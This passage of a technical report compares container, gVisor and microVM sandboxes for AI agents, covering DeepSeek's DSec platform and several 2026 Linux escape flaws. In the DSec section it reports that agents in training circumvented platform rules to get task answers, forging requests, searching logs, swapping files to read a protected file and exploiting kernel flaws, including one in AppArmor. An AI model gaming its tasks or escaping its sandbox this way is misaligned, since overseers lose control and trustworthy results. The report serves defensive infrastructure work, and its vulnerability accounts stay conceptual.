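| gVisor | 91,161 | 11.3% |

Firecracker and gVisor both ran more of the host kernel's code than an ordinary process did, even though they move system calls into a guest kernel or the Sentry. Firecracker needs KVM, and gVisor needs the host for files, memory and network packets despite having its own code for all three. The separation had a much greater effect on how often the host code ran. In the memory test, the host function that sets up new memory mappings ran over a million times for the container, about 5,400 times for gVisor and 3,700 for Firecracker, because gVisor and Firecracker get memory from the host in large pieces.

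The line count does not show that gVisor is as exposed as a container, because it covers only the kernel code that ordinary workloads used, whereas an attacker will try everything within reach. Docker's default rules allowed the container all but 44 of about 350 system calls, so a hostile program could have reached much code that the tests never ran. gVisor's filter allowed the Sentry 53 calls, and Firecracker's allowed its monitor 36. Although the same kernel lines may run under gVisor, a program inside it cannot choose the arguments of the calls that reach the host.

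The study shows that both systems rely on the host kernel. They still do, though the exact numbers have probably changed. Anjali and colleagues ran gVisor on its KVM platform, where the calculation test alone used about 3,500 lines of KVM's processor-specific code that systrap, the current default, does not need. gVisor also used the host's layered file system, but the Sentry's own overlay has since taken over part of that work. Anjali and colleagues suggest measuring all the kernel code that a sandbox could reach, which would be a better basis for claims about security.

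## DeepSeek's sandbox platform: containers and virtual machines at scale

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trains and tests its models on a platform that offers both containers and virtual machines. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, published in September 2026, reports production figures from the platform that a benchmark lasting a few minutes cannot provide, such as how long agents keep their sandboxes and what the agents break.

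### Four kinds of sandbox

A training program requests sandboxes from DSec through a Python library and has to choose the type itself.

| Sandbox | Typical work | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reused container | Short scripts, compiling, testing GPU code | No new sandbox for each call |
| Container | Repairing software projects, general tool use | Starts fast, and many fit on a server |
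| Firecracker microVM | Security tasks, computer use | Has its own kernel and still runs Linux programs |
| Full virtual machine | Android, graphics | Runs a complete operating system of any kind |

DSec starts the reused containers before any request arrives. Each one runs a task and cleans up before taking the next. DeepSeek describes the cleanup as "best-effort", so a file from one task could remain for the next, as can happen with a reused isolate or Lambda machine. DeepSeek limits these containers to short tasks that need nothing from an earlier call. For tests of GPU code, DSec first compiles the code in a container without a GPU, so that compilation doesn't occupy scarce GPUs.

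The other types keep their state between commands, which an agent needs when it installs a library and then runs tests that use it. DeepSeek prefers microVMs when a shared kernel is unsuitable, for example when the task is to write an exploit. Full virtual machines use QEMU and need the most memory and processor time. Containers and microVMs make up most of DSec's sandboxes and use most of its resources. The production figures below cover only these two types.

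### Many containers behind one hardware boundary

DSec runs its containers inside large QEMU virtual machines, called worker machines. Containers in the same worker machine share its Linux kernel, and only that kernel's rules separate them from each other. A hardware boundary separates the worker machine from the physical server. An agent that exploits a kernel bug could therefore take over every other container in its worker machine, but it would need another flaw, in QEMU or KVM, to reach the server.

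Virtual machines helped DeepSeek run more sandboxes on each server, although they usually reduce the number a server can hold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on one of the company's models, explains that thousands of containers on one kernel compete for the locks that protect its internal data. Large servers also divide their memory into regions, and each processor core reaches the nearest region fastest. DeepSeek tied each worker virtual machine to one region, so its containers use nearby memory and compete only with each other for kernel locks. With similar tasks, a server could then run more than 2,500 containers before they slowed measurably, up from roughly 1,000.

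Replit, a service on which people build software with AI agents, gives each sandbox its own virtual machine. It recently finished moving hundreds of millions of projects from Docker containers to microVMs. Containers now separate only the processes within one sandbox (Abdulhussein, 2026, *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1*). Replit chose the virtual machine monitor Cloud Hypervisor partly because it can add a disk to a running machine, which lets Replit boot machines in advance and attach a customer's files when the customer arrives.

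The two designs suit different tenants. Replit runs code for many customers, who could harm each other if they shared a kernel. DSec mostly runs DeepSeek's own training and evaluation jobs, so code that attacks neighbouring containers damages the company's own work.

### Long sessions and idle processors

DeepSeek divides DSec into units. One unit has nearly 160 servers, or nodes, with about 30,000 processor cores and 250 TB of memory in total. It runs about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, with up to about 380,000 at once. The average is about 35 new sandboxes a second, but requests arrive in bursts of more than 5,000 a second because a single training job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes.

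To place a sandbox, DSec picks a few suitable nodes at random and chooses the least loaded. Its information about the nodes may be slightly out of date, so the chosen node makes a final check and can reject the sandbox. This lets several copies of the scheduler run without coordinating on every request.

In samples from early 2026, the median container lived for 17.4 minutes and the median microVM for 15.5 minutes. One in a hundred lasted more than three hours. About 90% of sandboxes of each type averaged no more than 5% of the processor time they had requested, because they were mostly idle while the model generated its next action.

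DSec can therefore allocate far more processor time than it has, as AWS does with Lambda. However, busy sandboxes can slow each other down, which can distort a test with a time limit. DeepSeek measured this with an agent that plays chess. When other work used half the node's capacity, each of the agent's steps took 45.2% longer than on an otherwise idle node. Giving the other work the lowest priority improved this by at most 3.4%, because two threads on the same core still competed for its resources. When DeepSeek also kept low-priority work off any core that was running the chess agent, the slowdown fell to 17.3%.

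This setting separates sandboxes by priority, not by owner, so two sandboxes with equal priority but different owners can still share a core. The setting therefore doesn't replace the side-channel precautions that Firecracker's developers recommend for multi-tenant hosts.

### Why microVMs hold more memory

A waiting sandbox uses little processor time but still occupies memory. Containers and microVMs both have this problem, and microVMs have two further sources of waste.

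MicroVMs can duplicate files in memory, because the host and each guest can keep the same data in their own page caches. If 100 microVMs on a node each read the same 500 MB of system files, the guests hold 50 GB of cached data and the host another 0.5 GB, although only 0.5 GB of it is unique.

The other is memory that the guest has finished using. When a program in a microVM exits, the guest kernel marks its memory as free, but the host still counts that memory as belonging to the guest. Containers avoid this because they share a kernel, which can give the freed memory to any of them. The guest kernel also tends to keep old file data cached, because most microVMs have more memory than they need.

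DeepSeek removes the duplicate copies with a virtual device called virtio-pmem, which presents a disk image to the guest as memory. The guest kernel reads files directly from the host's copy instead of keeping its own. All guests that use the same image share one copy, so the 100 microVMs in the example would need 0.5 GB instead of 50.5 GB. Sharing works well for DSec because its microVMs used only two base images in the week that DeepSeek sampled.

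Virtio-pmem is unsuitable for large disks. The guest kernel keeps a 64-byte record in memory for every 4 KiB page of the disk, so a 128 GB disk would use 2 GB of guest memory for these records. First reads can also be slower, because the guest may have to wait for each page, whereas an ordinary virtual disk can fetch data ahead in large batches. DeepSeek therefore uses virtio-pmem only for read-only system files and tools.

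DSec recovers unused memory through a Linux feature that lets the guest report free pages to the host. By default, the guest reports only whole blocks of 2 MiB, each made up of 512 ordinary pages, so a single page in use prevents it from reporting the block. DSec therefore runs DAMON, a Linux monitor that samples which pages programs have used recently, and has the guest discard cached file data that has not been read for some time. This frees scattered pages, which the guest kernel can combine into complete blocks and report. The host then takes the memory back, and the guest can reread the discarded data from disk if needed.

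DeepSeek tested both remedies with a real training workload in Firecracker microVMs. The microVMs ran directly on physical servers, each with 192 cores and 1.5 TB of memory, in a test cluster separate from production. DeepSeek compared four set-ups: neither remedy, each one alone, and both together.

| Remedy | Effect on host memory | Effect on the processor |
|---|---|---|
| Shared file mappings | Peak use fell by 40.2% | Peak use rose from 26.5% to 41.4% |
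| Reclaiming idle pages | Use over time fell by 21.2%, with little change in the peak | No significant change |

A 40.2% lower peak in memory use lets a node hold about 67% more sandboxes if memory is the only limit and they all peak at once. Lower memory use over time helps when sandboxes peak at different times, because one can use memory that another has returned. The two remedies together used the least memory. The higher processor peak was brief, and DeepSeek thinks slower first reads may have caused part of it. For nodes short of processor time, DeepSeek suggests reclaiming idle pages and keeping ordinary virtual disks.

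Sharing one copy of a file also reopens the file-timing leak between sandboxes, which matters less for DeepSeek's own training runs than for a service with several customers.

*Tide* deals with free memory that the guest cannot report. An agent's control program stays in memory for the whole session, while a compiler or test run may need a lot of memory for only a few seconds. The guest kernel mixes their pages in the same 2 MiB blocks, so many blocks remain partly occupied after the tool exits. Tide gives the control program and each tool separate blocks, so the host can take back all of a tool's blocks when the tool finishes. During a long wait for the model, the host can also move the control program's memory to disk.

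The Tide paper compares Tide with Firecracker machines that already reported free pages, using replays of recorded sessions of six tasks with each of three coding agents. Tide used 34% to 45% less memory over time, not counting the memory in use when each session began, and the sessions took 1% to 5% longer. The comparison did not include DAMON, so Tide might save less memory on DSec. Tide also requires changes to the guest kernel, the monitor and the agent's control program, whereas DSec's remedies use existing Linux features.

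DSec can save more resources when a training job loses its GPUs to another job. The job's sandboxes are then idle but must keep their state. DSec freezes the containers and moves much of their memory to disk. For a microVM, it saves a snapshot and stops the Firecracker process, which releases all the guest's memory. The next request to a paused sandbox resumes it automatically.

### How many nodes for 100,000 sandboxes

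Suppose an operator needs to keep 100,000 sandboxes running at once. DeepSeek gives two sets of production densities. The highest it has observed in stable operation are at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on a node. On one sampled day in early 2026, the peaks were 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs. Dividing 100,000 by each density and rounding up gives the number of nodes:

| Density used | Container nodes | MicroVM nodes |
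|---|---|---|
| Highest observed | 32 | 125 |
| Peak on the sampled day | 96 | 191 |

MicroVMs need about four times as many nodes as containers in the first row and twice as many in the second. The number of nodes needed for containers varies threefold depending on which figures are used, which is more than the difference between containers and microVMs on the sampled day.

Neither row is a controlled comparison. DeepSeek doesn't say whether the container and microVM nodes had the same processors and memory. In its tests, the microVMs ran on whole servers, while the containers ran in a virtual machine with half as many cores and a third of the memory. Containers and microVMs also run different tasks. A security task in a microVM may need more memory than a small code repair in a container, and the repair would still need less than the security task if it ran in a microVM.

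The sampled peaks also depend on how many sandboxes researchers requested that day, so the nodes may have had room for more. The container peak is close to the limit of roughly 1,000 that DeepSeek gives for its nodes before it tied worker machines to memory regions, so the two rows may describe different versions of the platform.

An operator should treat these numbers as a range to test with its own tasks, and add spare nodes for failures and bursts. As a rough check, the unit's nodes average about 1.6 TB of memory each, which would allow about 2 GB for each of 800 microVMs or 0.5 GB for each of 3,200 containers. If each task needs 2 GB, replacing microVMs with containers will not fit four times as many on a node.

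### When images take longer than booting

An agent that repairs a project needs the project's code, the right versions of its libraries and tools to work with. In DeepSeek's samples, container images for common programming languages averaged between 4.1 GB and 12.1 GB. Downloading a 6 GB image at 1 GB a second takes six seconds, while a full Firecracker boot took about one second in tests by Segarra and colleagues. Thousands of sandboxes starting together also have to share the network and disks.

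Nodes can't avoid the download by storing every image locally, because they don't have enough space. In one week, DSec's sandboxes used more than 130 TB of images and project files, while a node in the test cluster had only 3.4 TB or 5.8 TB of local storage. Each image also tends to serve few sandboxes. Within one job, half of the container images served three or fewer, and the median microVM image served one.

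Sandboxes read only a small part of each image, between 4.2% and 13.3% in the samples. For the average Python image, that is about 360 MB out of 6 GB. DSec therefore leaves the images on a shared storage system and fetches data only when a program reads it. For containers, the node stores an index of each image's file names and locations, so finding a file doesn't take many small network requests. DSec writes the agent's changes to the node's own disk.

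DeepSeek tested this by starting 8,192 containers on ten nodes for a real evaluation job:

| Method | Time to finish the job | Data written to each node's disk |
|---|---|---|
| Images already on the node | About 35 minutes | About 600 GB |
| Data loaded on demand | About 35 minutes | About 700 GB |
| Full download before start | Over 60 minutes | Over 1,600 GB |

Full downloads delayed container creation throughout the first 20 minutes. Loading on demand saved about 25 minutes, far more than cutting a sandbox's boot time from one second to a tenth of a second could save. The result depends on fast shared storage, which DeepSeek already had for training its models, with two 400-gigabit network connections in each storage server.

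Preparing the files inside the sandbox can take just as long. DeepSeek compared two ways of adding the project's code and tools to a base image. The job took 79 minutes with compressed archives, which every sandbox had to unpack for itself, and 45 minutes with ready-made read-only layers that the kernel could place on top of the base image. Both runs replayed the same recorded commands instead of using a live model, so the model's choices could not affect the difference.

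Separate layers also simplify updates, because DeepSeek can update a tool by rebuilding only that tool. DSec's containers used more than 100,000 different sets of project files in the sampled week. If each set were packaged in the same image as the agent's tools, updating a widely used tool would mean rebuilding every image that contained it.

The type of sandbox affects loading. Firecracker cannot share a host folder, so DSec presents the layers to each microVM as virtual disks. The guest's writable disk mixes its index with the data, so looking up a file name may require a request to the shared storage. DSec reduces the delay by fetching 256 KiB at a time and caching it on the node. DeepSeek's published loading test covered only containers, so it doesn't show how much slower microVMs are.

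When DSec's own nodes are more than 80% busy, it moves some containers to rented cloud machines. It can only move tasks whose image data has already been copied to the cloud. DeepSeek has copied 30 TB, enough for 70% of container tasks, and the rest have to stay in its own data centre.

### The file search that crashed a kernel

One agent on DSec ran `grep`, the standard Linux tool for searching text, on every file from the top of the file system down. Developers do this too, usually by mistake. The search reached `/proc`, which looks like an ordinary folder but contains no stored files. When a program reads a file there, the kernel runs code to produce the contents.

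The search then opened `/proc/kpagecgroup`. According to Linux man-pages' *proc_kpagecgroup(5)* (2024), this file lists the control group to which the kernel charges each page of memory. A bug in the code that produced the list crashed the kernel when the search read the file, even though the agent had not tried to attack anything.

Firecracker's designers argued that most kernel bugs are in code that ordinary programs rarely use. An agent can reach such code by accident because it tries commands that no developer chose in advance. Security reviewers who consider only deliberate attacks would therefore underestimate how often a shared kernel fails.

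Where the hardware boundary sits determines how many sandboxes a crash stops. In a microVM, a crash stops only the agent's own guest. In a DSec container, it stops the worker machine and every container inside it, but the hardware boundary keeps the physical server and its other worker machines running. If the containers ran directly on the server, the whole server would fail. gVisor would probably have prevented this crash, because the Sentry produces its own version of `/proc`.

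Suppose a platform runs 3 million sandboxes a day and one in 100,000 crashes its kernel, causing 30 crashes. With microVMs, the platform loses 30 sandboxes. If 400 containers share each kernel, it loses 12,000, or 0.4% of the day's total. These figures only illustrate how the loss grows with sharing, because DeepSeek publishes neither a crash rate nor the number of containers on each worker machine. An operator can usually rerun a few lost training tasks, so containers may still be cheaper overall. The loss is more serious for a customer who loses hours of unsaved work because a stranger's file search crashed the shared kernel.

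Crashes also complicate training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains that DeepSeek counts a run as failed if the agent crashes its environment, and signals this to the training system. When sandboxes share a kernel, one agent's crash can also end its neighbours' runs, and the operator has to avoid counting those as the neighbours' failures. DSec limits how many runs a crash affects by keeping different users' sandboxes apart, although this leaves some nodes less full.

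In another crash, an agent on a security task ran attack commands in its own container instead of sending them to a separate target machine, and the commands brought down the underlying kernel. This supports DeepSeek's use of microVMs for security work, because an agent learning to exploit Linux needs a kernel it can break without stopping other agents' work.

Other agents deliberately worked around the platform's rules to find answers to their tasks. They searched DSec's logs, sent forged requests to the program that runs their commands, and looked for finished code on the servers that supply software packages. DeepSeek responded with AppArmor, a part of Linux that restricts which files and local connections a process may use, and with separate network rules for each sandbox. After that, one agent tried to read a protected file with a rare command that exchanges the contents of two files.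 The attempt damaged the file system's internal records, and the kernel shut the file system down.

A rule can block a dangerous file or command once somebody knows about it. DeepSeek acknowledges that its access controls are not a general defence against kernel bugs. During training, its agents exploited recently published Linux flaws, including one in AppArmor itself.

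## Copy Fail, Januscape and PwnEscape: three Linux flaws of 2026

DeepSeek's agents exploited Linux flaws that other people had already published. Three flaws that researchers published in 2026 were in different layers of the system beneath a sandbox. Copy Fail was in kernel code that any ordinary program could call, Januscape was in KVM, and PwnEscape was in the host code that carries a virtual machine's network traffic. They exposed different kinds of sandbox and took different amounts of work to fix.

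### Copy Fail and the shared page cache

The security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) on 29 April 2026. The bug was in a module that gives ordinary programs access to the kernel's encryption code. It let a program with no special rights change the contents of files in the page cache without changing the files on disk. Any other program on that kernel would then read the altered contents, and the attacker could become root. A short public script did this reliably on almost every Linux system released since 2017, according to Srnka (2026), in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431). Here's why*.

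Few programs need this access to the encryption code, so most sandboxes were exposed through a feature they never used. In a mailing-list discussion on Openwall (2026), developers named iwd, a Wi-Fi program, as one of those that still need the interface and so prevent general-purpose Linux distributions from removing it. The kernel maintainer responsible for the interface has since accepted a patch that marks it as deprecated.

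Daytona, which sells sandboxes for AI agents, ran containers from several customers on some of its hosts. Daytona's *Security Update* (2026) reports that code in a sandbox could trigger the flaw and alter cached files that another customer's sandbox on the same host would read. Daytona did not see an escape to the host in its own tests, and it found no sign in its logs that anyone had attacked it this way.

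Daytona repaired every affected host within 12 hours of the disclosure. It installed patched kernels where they were available and blocked the faulty module from loading on the other hosts. In the meantime, it accepted no new customers so that an attacker could not open an account to exploit the flaw. It also replaced the credentials its hosts use to contact its control system. Daytona had a head start because it was already moving its hosts to a newer kernel and had finished some.

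Copy Fail could do more damage on other container hosts. According to an advisory that Miggo reproduces, anyone allowed to start a pod on Talos Linux, a distribution built for Kubernetes, could use the flaw to take over the whole machine. The outcome depends on whether privileged programs on the host use files whose cached copies a container can change.

When Theori published the flaw, most distributions had no fix ready, so Docker tried to block the interface with its own rules. The first version broke 32-bit programs. Such rules also help only where they are switched on, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Daytona's open-source edition starts its containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's default seccomp and AppArmor rules. Users of that edition would presumably have had to block the module on the host instead.

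### Copy Fail behind a second kernel

Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude from gVisor's design that Copy Fail largely did not affect it, because the Sentry does not forward this kind of request to the host. They did not try the attack. Their conclusion is consistent with a 2020 case in which another Linux flaw could not be exploited in gVisor because the Sentry lacked the affected feature.

E2B runs each sandbox in a Firecracker microVM. The day after the disclosure, Srnka wrote in an E2B statement that its sandboxes were unaffected "by design". That is right about the boundary between customers, since a microVM's programs use the guest's page cache and cannot call the host's encryption code. But a guest kernel can contain the same bug, which could let code inside the guest become root there. In its *Security advisory* (2026), the cloud provider Hyperstack told customers to apply a mitigation,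 which did not require a reboot, in every Linux virtual machine they ran.

Root inside the guest often gives an agent nothing new. Docker Sandboxes, for example, grants it from the start. The bug matters more when several users' containers share one guest, as on DeepSeek's worker machines, or when the operator relies on rules that the guest kernel enforces, as in Claude Cowork.

In May the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed a similar flaw, Dirty Frag, which also altered the page cache and gave root on most major distributions, according to The Hacker News (2026). AWS reported that Fragnesia, another flaw that gave local users root, did not affect Amazon Linux because Amazon does not include the module that contained it. Operators who had patched only Copy Fail were therefore exposed again within weeks, though removing unneeded modules might have protected them from some of the later flaws.

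### Januscape and virtual machines inside virtual machines

Kim also found Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), a nested virtualisation flaw that became public in July. The processor can handle two sets of page tables, the guest's and KVM's. A guest running inside another guest adds a third, so KVM has to combine two of the sets in software. The code that does this dates from before processors could handle two sets, a feature that made it unnecessary for ordinary guests.

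KVM keeps the combined tables to reuse later. When choosing one, it checked which memory the table described but not what kind of table it was. A guest could exploit this to corrupt the host kernel's memory. The fix added one line that makes KVM check both, according to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*.

Root.cz's *Januscape* traces the mistake to an August 2010 change and dates the fix to 19 June 2026. An attacker needed root in the guest and a host that allowed that guest to use nested virtualisation. The attack did not involve the virtual machine monitor, so using a small monitor or confining it with a jailer would not have prevented it. Kim says an unpublished version runs code on the host. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Google paid Kim $250,000.

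Januscape probably did not threaten most Firecracker sandboxes, because they do not need to run virtual machines of their own. It mainly endangered cloud providers that rent out machines with nested virtualisation, including machines on which customers run microVMs. Arrakis, a microVM sandbox built on Cloud Hypervisor, met both of Januscape's conditions by default, because it runs untrusted code as root and gives that code access to a working copy of KVM inside the guest. Andronchik and Lokhmakov, who tested Arrakis, had criticised the KVM access as needless attack surface some weeks before Januscape became public.

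Januscape could also affect machines that run no untrusted guests. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux and similar distributions, any local user can open the device file that controls KVM, and The Hacker News reports that such a user could exploit the bug to become root. An operator who confines an agent with host-kernel rules on such a machine should use rules that also hide that device.

Operators had to patch the host kernel to fix Januscape. According to trackr.live, they also need a separate fix for CVE-2026-46113, a second flaw in the same code. Distributions add fixes to old kernels without adopting a new version number, so operators have to check the distributor's advisory instead of comparing versions. Those who cannot reboot quickly may be able to use live patching, which replaces code in a running kernel. Turning off nested virtualisation is the most reliable protection, but a provider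 that rents it out would be withdrawing a service its customers depend on.

Nested virtualisation was already known to be dangerous. Wilhelm (2021), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, had found flaws in KVM's support for it on Intel processors and then examined the AMD version. At the time, every publicly available exploit against this kind of virtual machine attacked QEMU, not KVM, according to the copy of Wilhelm's article on Vulners. Wilhelm expected a KVM flaw to be especially valuable because it would work against providers whose monitors were private. KVM has other weak points too. In June 2026 Kim published ITScape, the first publicly demonstrated escape from a KVM guest on ARM processors. It exploited a flaw in KVM's handling of interrupts.

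### PwnEscape and the host's network code

Vercel, a web hosting company, sells sandboxes for AI-generated code. Each sandbox is a Firecracker microVM with a container inside it, running on a physical server that Vercel rents from AWS. In August 2026 Vercel invited people to break out of the sandboxes, offering up to $50,000 per report and up to $1 million in total. Vercel stated in the rules that the microVM, not the container, was the security boundary.

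Paulos Yibelo, a researcher at the security company pwn.ai, received the $50,000 maximum. Vercel's chief executive announced the discovery as a flaw in KVM, as Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reported. The technical account published in October showed that PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) was in the host kernel's IPv4 networking code, not in KVM or Firecracker.

A network packet carries a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damage. To save work, a guest can leave the checksum for the host to calculate, with a note of where to write it in the packet. The host kernel did not check this note carefully enough, so part of a packet could change after the kernel had approved it, and the kernel would then use memory outside the packet. Sandlock has to guard against the same kind of mistake.

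Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* reports that Yibelo's team could read about 32 bytes of host memory with each packet on Vercel's production servers. The container inside the microVM did not prevent this. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that the team took full control of a host only on its own laboratory machines, where the tests also crashed a server and its virtual machines. Nobody has publicly reported a malicious attack.

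The laboratory demonstration ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer. iTnews points out that production systems are not meant to run this way. But the jailer would not have stopped the memory leak, which happened in the host kernel. It might not have stopped a takeover either, because the host kernel enforces the jailer's limits and the researchers could change that kernel's memory, though the demonstration did not test this.

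Monitors commonly run as root outside the laboratory too. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests of three microVM products with default settings, all three monitors ran with full administrator rights on the host. E2B's and Arrakis's monitors had seccomp filters on all or nearly all of their threads, but microsandbox's had none.

AWS said on 15 October that its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were unaffected and that customers did not need to take any action. The statement covers the systems that AWS operates. Vercel rents its servers from EC2, and a customer who rents a whole physical server and runs Firecracker on it is responsible for the host kernel. Lambda also uses Firecracker, so the choice of monitor did not by itself determine who was exposed.

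Any guest with a suitable virtual network card could threaten an unpatched Linux host, whichever monitor it used. Programs in ordinary containers or in gVisor were probably less of a threat, because the host kernel or the Sentry builds their packets and the programs do not normally supply the checksum note. If so, moving such a program into a virtual machine would have protected the host from Copy Fail but exposed it to PwnEscape. A guest with no network card could not have sent the packets, which is another reason to withhold network access from code that does not need it.

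Gerke dates the bug to a Linux version from 2008. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reports that Linux's network developers accepted the fix on 8 October 2026 and that it reached the mainline kernel on 14 October. That was six weeks after Vercel's challenge had ended. Debian, Amazon Linux and Proxmox released patched kernels during October, but Ubuntu and SUSE had not finished releasing theirs by the end of the month. Michael S. Tsirkin, who wrote the fix, described it as an additional safeguard and planned more thorough checks.

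Patching the guest does not help, and installing a new host kernel normally means rebooting the host. According to Clubic, the hosting company Netcup began rebooting its servers, while Hetzner, another host, first loaded a temporary filter into the running kernels. According to Desde Linux's *PwnEscape*, the researchers praised Vercel for protecting its customers quickly and warning other affected providers.

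The two rewards reflect the rules of each programme and are a poor measure of how serious the flaws were. Google paid five times as much for Januscape as Vercel paid for PwnEscape, although PwnEscape did not depend on an optional feature such as nested virtualisation. Vercel's chief technology officer, Malte Ubl, has suggested a common fund for flaws that affect the whole industry.

### A Kata flaw that needed only a broken image

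In January 2026 Kata Containers disclosed a flaw in how it handled container images that are malformed or contain no files. According to the official description, reproduced in vuln.today's *CVE-2026-24054* (2026), the host's container software supplied an empty folder in place of such an image. Kata mistook this folder for a disk and attached the host disk that stored it to the guest. The host and the guest could then both change the same file system without coordinating, which could damage it or force the host to make its disk read-only.

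The flaw has the highest severity rating, 10.0. The official description mentions only damage to the host's storage, and the rating includes no loss of confidential data, though vuln.today calls the flaw a sandbox escape. An agent that builds its own images could trigger the flaw by accident. Operators fixed it by updating to Kata 3.26.0.

### Rebooting a host, replacing a monitor or updating a library

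The work needed to fix a flaw depends largely on where it is. The table includes two other examples, a flaw in Firecracker's own code and one in vm2, a JavaScript sandbox library similar to SandboxJS.

| Flaw | Permanent repair | Temporary protection |
|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail, for containers | New host kernel | Block the faulty module |
| Copy Fail, inside a virtual machine | New guest kernel | Block the module in the guest |
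| Januscape | New host kernel, or a live patch | Turn off nested virtualisation |
| PwnEscape | New host kernel and a reboot | Filter packets on the host |
| Firecracker, CVE-2026-5747 | New version of Firecracker | Avoid the affected device type |
| Kata, CVE-2026-24054 | New version of Kata | Accept only checked images |
| vm2 | New version of the library | Tighten its settings |

Rebooting a machine stops every sandbox on it. An operator can avoid interrupting work by sending new sandboxes elsewhere and waiting for the old ones to finish, but on DeepSeek's platform one sandbox in a hundred lasted more than three hours. An operator that emptied a tenth of its servers at a time, allowing three and a half hours for each group, would need 35 hours. Daytona could finish in 12 hours partly because blocking a module let it protect a host without replacing the kernel.

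Firecracker is an ordinary program, so an operator can replace it without rebooting. New microVMs use the new version immediately, and existing ones keep the old version until they end. Half of DeepSeek's microVMs ended within 15.5 minutes, so on a similar platform most sandboxes would be running the new version within the hour. In April, AWS (2026) disclosed CVE-2026-5747, a flaw through which a guest with root could crash Firecracker using one of its virtual devices and, under further conditions, might run code on the host. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a flaw from January that could cause the jailer to overwrite files on the host.

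Fixing a flaw in a language-level sandbox usually takes only a library update and an application restart. GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* describes a flaw that appeared when developers copied an example from vm2's instructions. The update stopped the attack GitLab found, but developers who let vm2 load files from too many folders remain at risk. GitLab advises against using vm2 for truly untrusted code because researchers have broken out of it so often.

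Even fixes that are easy to install may go uninstalled for a long time. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found in May that Arrakis had not changed its version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, during which Cloud Hypervisor had published 12 new versions, two of them with fixes for serious flaws. E2B's open-source edition still used a vulnerable version of Firecracker by default at least 44 days after the fix for CVE-2026-5747. Outsiders cannot see which version E2B uses in its own cloud service. Daytona's open-source edition was up to date, though it relies on ordinary containers and so has the weakest boundary of the products they tested.

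gVisor's users had the opposite experience. Its developers had released fixes for four recent flaws between 5 and 15 months before announcing them, so anyone who installed new versions regularly already had the protection. Keeping up with updates matters for AI agents in particular. In a 2026 benchmark from the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute that asked agents to break out of containers, every success came from a misconfiguration or a known flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*.

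### Whether virtual machines fail less

The events of 2026 suggest that virtual machines may have lost their special status. Within about five months, researchers demonstrated three ways to escape from a guest to a Linux host: ITScape, Januscape and PwnEscape. In May, the Cloud Hypervisor project also disclosed its first flaw that could lead to an escape. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* quotes security specialists who rank attacks on hypervisors among the most damaging in cloud computing.

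The other reading is that virtual machines fail less often and expose less code to attack. Copy Fail supports this reading because any program in a container could reach the faulty code, a working attack was public from the first day, and related flaws appeared within weeks. A microVM kept attacks on all of these flaws from reaching the host kernel. Januscape also fits, since it required root in the guest and a feature that most sandboxes don't need.

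PwnEscape fits less well, because most sandboxes with internet access have a virtual network card and many give the agent root. The faulty code was also outside the two components that people usually count when they call a virtual machine's attack surface small. PwnEscape weakens the Firecracker designers' case for relying on heavily used kernel code. IPv4 is among the most heavily used code in Linux, yet the bug remained there for 18 years. Heavy use is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a hostile guest can send combinations of packet and instructions that ordinary traffic never contains.

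The second reading still has better support, provided that "less code" includes the host's network and storage code as well as KVM and the monitor. Having fewer targets probably lowers the number of usable flaws, but it does not make any one flaw less harmful. One year of discoveries is too short a record to estimate how often more will be found.

### Counting flaws when AI helps to find them

Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the flaws published in the two years to 20 May 2026. The Linux kernel had about 3,500, and the five isolation programs they studied had 11 in total: four in `runc`, three in gVisor, two each in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, and none in libkrun, the monitor that microsandbox uses.

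This does not make a container 300 times as likely to fail as a virtual machine. Many kernel flaws are in drivers and features that code in a sandbox cannot reach. New entries are also added to the kernel's count long after the event, and the number listed for May 2025 rose from 28 to 86 in six weeks. Flaws count against the component that contains them, so Januscape and PwnEscape would add two to the kernel's total and none to Firecracker's, although both could let a hostile guest reach its host.

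A low vulnerability count may only mean that few people have looked for flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank libkrun because they found no automated testing by its developers and no academic study of its security. gVisor's developers publish the results of their automated tests, while Firecracker's public code includes no such tests. Lists for the same program also differ. The gVisor total includes two information leaks from 2024 that are missing from the four-entry list on releasealert.dev.

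Such records are more useful for showing how each kind of sandbox fails. All four `runc` flaws could let code escape to the host, and the three from November 2025 involved similar mistakes in how `runc` sets up a container's file system. None of gVisor's three flaws allowed an escape. This difference fits their designs, since `runc` has to prepare each container on a kernel that the untrusted code will share.

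AI makes comparisons over time harder. Yibelo's team found PwnEscape in three days with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and spent less than $700 on the model. The researchers directed the search and checked the results, and the figure excludes their time and the software they had built around the model. GitLab also found the vm2 flaw with AI tools. In July, SC Media quoted Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who expected such tools to expose more 10- or 15-year-old bugs over the following 12 to 18 months. PwnEscape, an even older bug, became public three months later.

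The number of published flaws will therefore probably rise for every kind of sandbox, whether or not the code is getting worse. For operators who install the fixes, the rise may mean that their systems are becoming safer. But attackers can buy the same searches at the same price and need not publish what they find. A clean record from before 2026 is weak evidence of security, because examining a neglected part of the kernel then took an expert months instead of a few days and a few hundred dollars.
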